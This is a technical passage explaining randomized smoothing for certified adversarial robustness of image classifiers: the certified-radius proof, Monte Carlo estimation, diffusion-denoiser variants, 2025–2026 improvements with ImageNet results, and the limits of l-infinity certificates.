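Each pixel value gets its own random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Suppose the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same label for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

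$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Earlier proofs for the same scheme gave smaller radii. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first of these proofs used bounds from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy answer reveals about one person's data.

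With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. If $f$ gave the same label to 99% of the noisy copies, the radius would be 1.16.

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12, which is 19 times as large. If the attacker changes all the values equally, the certificate covers only 0.42/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. It does cover a change of 8/255 to any set of about 400 of the 150,528 values.

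The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it typically moves each value by half the full range, and its $\ell_2$ norm on the same image is about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change may drown out the small adversarial one.

### Why the guarantee holds for any classifier

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and $f$ returns A for 90% of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The attack succeeds if $f$ returns B for more than half of the shifted copies.

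The defender knows nothing about $f$ except the 90%, so the proof must hold for the worst possible $f$. That classifier returns B on the 10% of the original cloud where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and returns B for everything beyond it. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, proves that no other classifier is worse.

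Only one dimension now matters. For a share $p_A$ of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary has to be at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. After the attacker moves the cloud, the share on the near side is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the general formula with $p_B = 1 - p_A$. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a perturbation of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

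The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate a certificate. It holds whether or not $f$ is differentiable, deterministic or a neural network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the black-box property that lets smoothing work with any classifier.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier with the same two probabilities changes its label. Real networks are rarely this worst case, so they are often more robust than their certificates guarantee. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

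### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise, abstain.

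If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If all agree, the bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. Each noise level therefore has a maximum radius, which grows very slowly with more samples.

The defender doesn't need the clean image. If a possibly altered image gets a radius of 0.63, and the attacker changed it by less than that, the clean image would have received the same label. That label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the correct label with a radius of at least a given size.

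### Adding a denoiser

A useful radius requires $f$ to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary networks do badly. Cohen's group trained their networks on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead left the network unchanged and put a denoiser $D$ in front of it, so that each vote came from $f(D(x+\varepsilon))$. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, this raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy was 31% when the ResNet-50 was treated as a black box and the denoiser was trained with other networks.

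The denoiser has to remove the noise that the defender added, but not the attacker's perturbation. The theorem treats the denoiser and the network as a single classifier, so its guarantee holds however well the denoiser works. If the denoiser works badly, fewer noisy copies get the right label, and the radius shrinks or the system abstains. An attacker can study the denoiser's weights and differentiate through it, but no perturbation inside the radius will change the label that $g$ returns.

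Salman and colleagues got better certificates when they trained the denoiser to preserve the network's label than when they trained it only to restore the pixels, even though the label-preserving denoiser left strange artefacts in the images. They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's, without access to the underlying models. This improved the certificates, although they tested only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each.

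Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were ready-made, and the group trained neither for the main results. Diffusion models shrink an image as they add noise, so the group rescaled each noisy copy and chose the time $t$ at which the model's noise matched their own:

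$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

DiffPure denoises in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used one large step. Many steps produced sharper images but invented details and sometimes changed what the image showed. The single step took far less computation, and its blurrier images were more faithful to the original and were classified correctly more often. *DensePure* (2022) keeps the many-step process but runs it several times on each noisy copy and takes a vote among the results.

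### Improvements since 2025

A single denoising step doesn't recover the image exactly. If the noise was $\sigma\epsilon$ and the model's estimate of it is $\sigma\tilde\epsilon$, the classifier receives

$$\hat x = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \tilde\epsilon).$$

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the error left after denoising grows with the noise and gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. They search for noise that makes this error most confusing to the classifier, much as PGD searches for a perturbation, and train the classifier on the resulting images.

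In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) combine the denoiser and the classifier in one network. They first train it to represent an image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then train it to predict the labels.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each image, which could let an attacker change the level by altering the image. They prove that the robustness guarantee still holds if the noise level stays constant within the certified radius. To ensure this, they choose the level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certificate, and report the smaller of the two radii. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

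The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at five $\ell_2$ radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
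| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

Better denoisers explain much of the improvement between 2020 and 2022, although the 2022 system also used a much stronger classifier. Hedayatnia's group reported the highest figures but tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points. When they tested Carlini's method with a classifier trained on denoised images, they got 68% at a radius of 0.5 and 49% at 1.5, so their own training added six or seven points at those radii.

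Most rows combine several systems, because the groups picked the best noise level for each radius. Carlini's system with $\sigma = 0.25$ certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0. With $\sigma = 1$, it certified 29.5% at a radius of 2 but only 50.0% at 0.5. Only the last row shows a single system, which Sun's group used for every radius.

### What a low-pass filter can contribute

A deterministic low-pass filter $P$ does not certify robustness by itself, because it does not limit how the classifier responds to a perturbation inside the passband. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise notes that defences that reduce an image to fewer dimensions had worked well as heuristics but had no guarantee.

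Awasthi and colleagues combined a projection with smoothing. They show that adding noise to the whole image and then projecting it is equivalent to projecting the image and adding noise only to what remains, since

$$P(x + \varepsilon) = Px + P\varepsilon.$$

The projection becomes part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies as before. The certificate requires the noise and the vote but not the projection, though removing the projection might make the certificate smaller.

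The projection helps by acting as a simple denoiser. A filter that keeps a quarter of the frequencies halves the $\ell_2$ norm of random noise, so the defender can double $\sigma$ without increasing the total noise that reaches the classifier. If the vote doesn't change, the radius also doubles. The certificate also covers any perturbation whose part inside the passband has $\ell_2$ norm below $R$, however large the rest is, because the filter removes the rest.

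Awasthi's group tested this on CIFAR-10 with a projection that kept the 200 most important of the 1,024 patterns in each colour channel. While certifying at least 35% of images at a radius of 1, their method kept a clean accuracy of about 65%, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. At very small radii, the projection made results slightly worse because it discards some useful detail.

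### Small guarantees for $\ell_\infty$ budgets

Certificates from Gaussian noise cover $\ell_2$ perturbations. An $\ell_\infty$ guarantee follows from dividing the radius by the square root of the number of values, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The largest radius in the table, 3, therefore covers changes of just under 2/255 to every value. The best system certified 29% of images at that radius. Certifying a budget of 8/255 would require a radius of about 12. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

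Using images with more pixels doesn't solve this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Doubling the width and height allows about twice the noise, and so about twice the $\ell_2$ radius, but it also doubles the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem either. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that gives an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee for every base classifier must grow with the number of pixels, until it overwhelms the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) showed that no noise does much better than Gaussian noise in this respect. These results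 assume that the defender uses only the vote. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests that using more information about the base classifier could give better certificates.

Small images need smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. Sun's system certified 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, which is below the 10% chance level, though networks trained for large radii do better. A budget of 2/255 corresponds to a radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5 after training the classifier on denoised images, and its clean accuracy was 91.2%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attacked with PGD had 74.7% accuracy at 2/255, but that figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the certified 65.5% is a lower bound.

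### Cost, abstentions and clean accuracy

Cohen's group took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on one graphics card. On a newer card, Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes for Carlini's method with 10,000 noisy copies, 52 minutes for *DensePure* with five denoising runs per copy, and six seconds for the smaller version of their own combined network.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that randomized smoothing still usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per image. They propose avoiding most of these by treating the network as approximately linear near each image. This is much faster, but the vote then comes from the approximation rather than the network, so the result is weaker than a proof that holds for any classifier.

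A defender who needs only a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen's ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of ordinary images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions by perturbing an image until two labels nearly tie, even if the perturbation is inside the certified radius.

Stronger noise also lowers accuracy on clean images. The classifier that Carlini's group used was 88.6% accurate on its own, but with smoothing its accuracy fell to 82.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.

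Because the system estimates the vote from samples, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses, and instead builds networks with a fixed limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. The guarantees for those networks carry no such chance of error, but the defender has to replace the classifier. For most uses, the 0.1% matters less than the number of images without a useful certificate. At a radius of 1, even the best system in the table left more than a third of ImageNet images without one.
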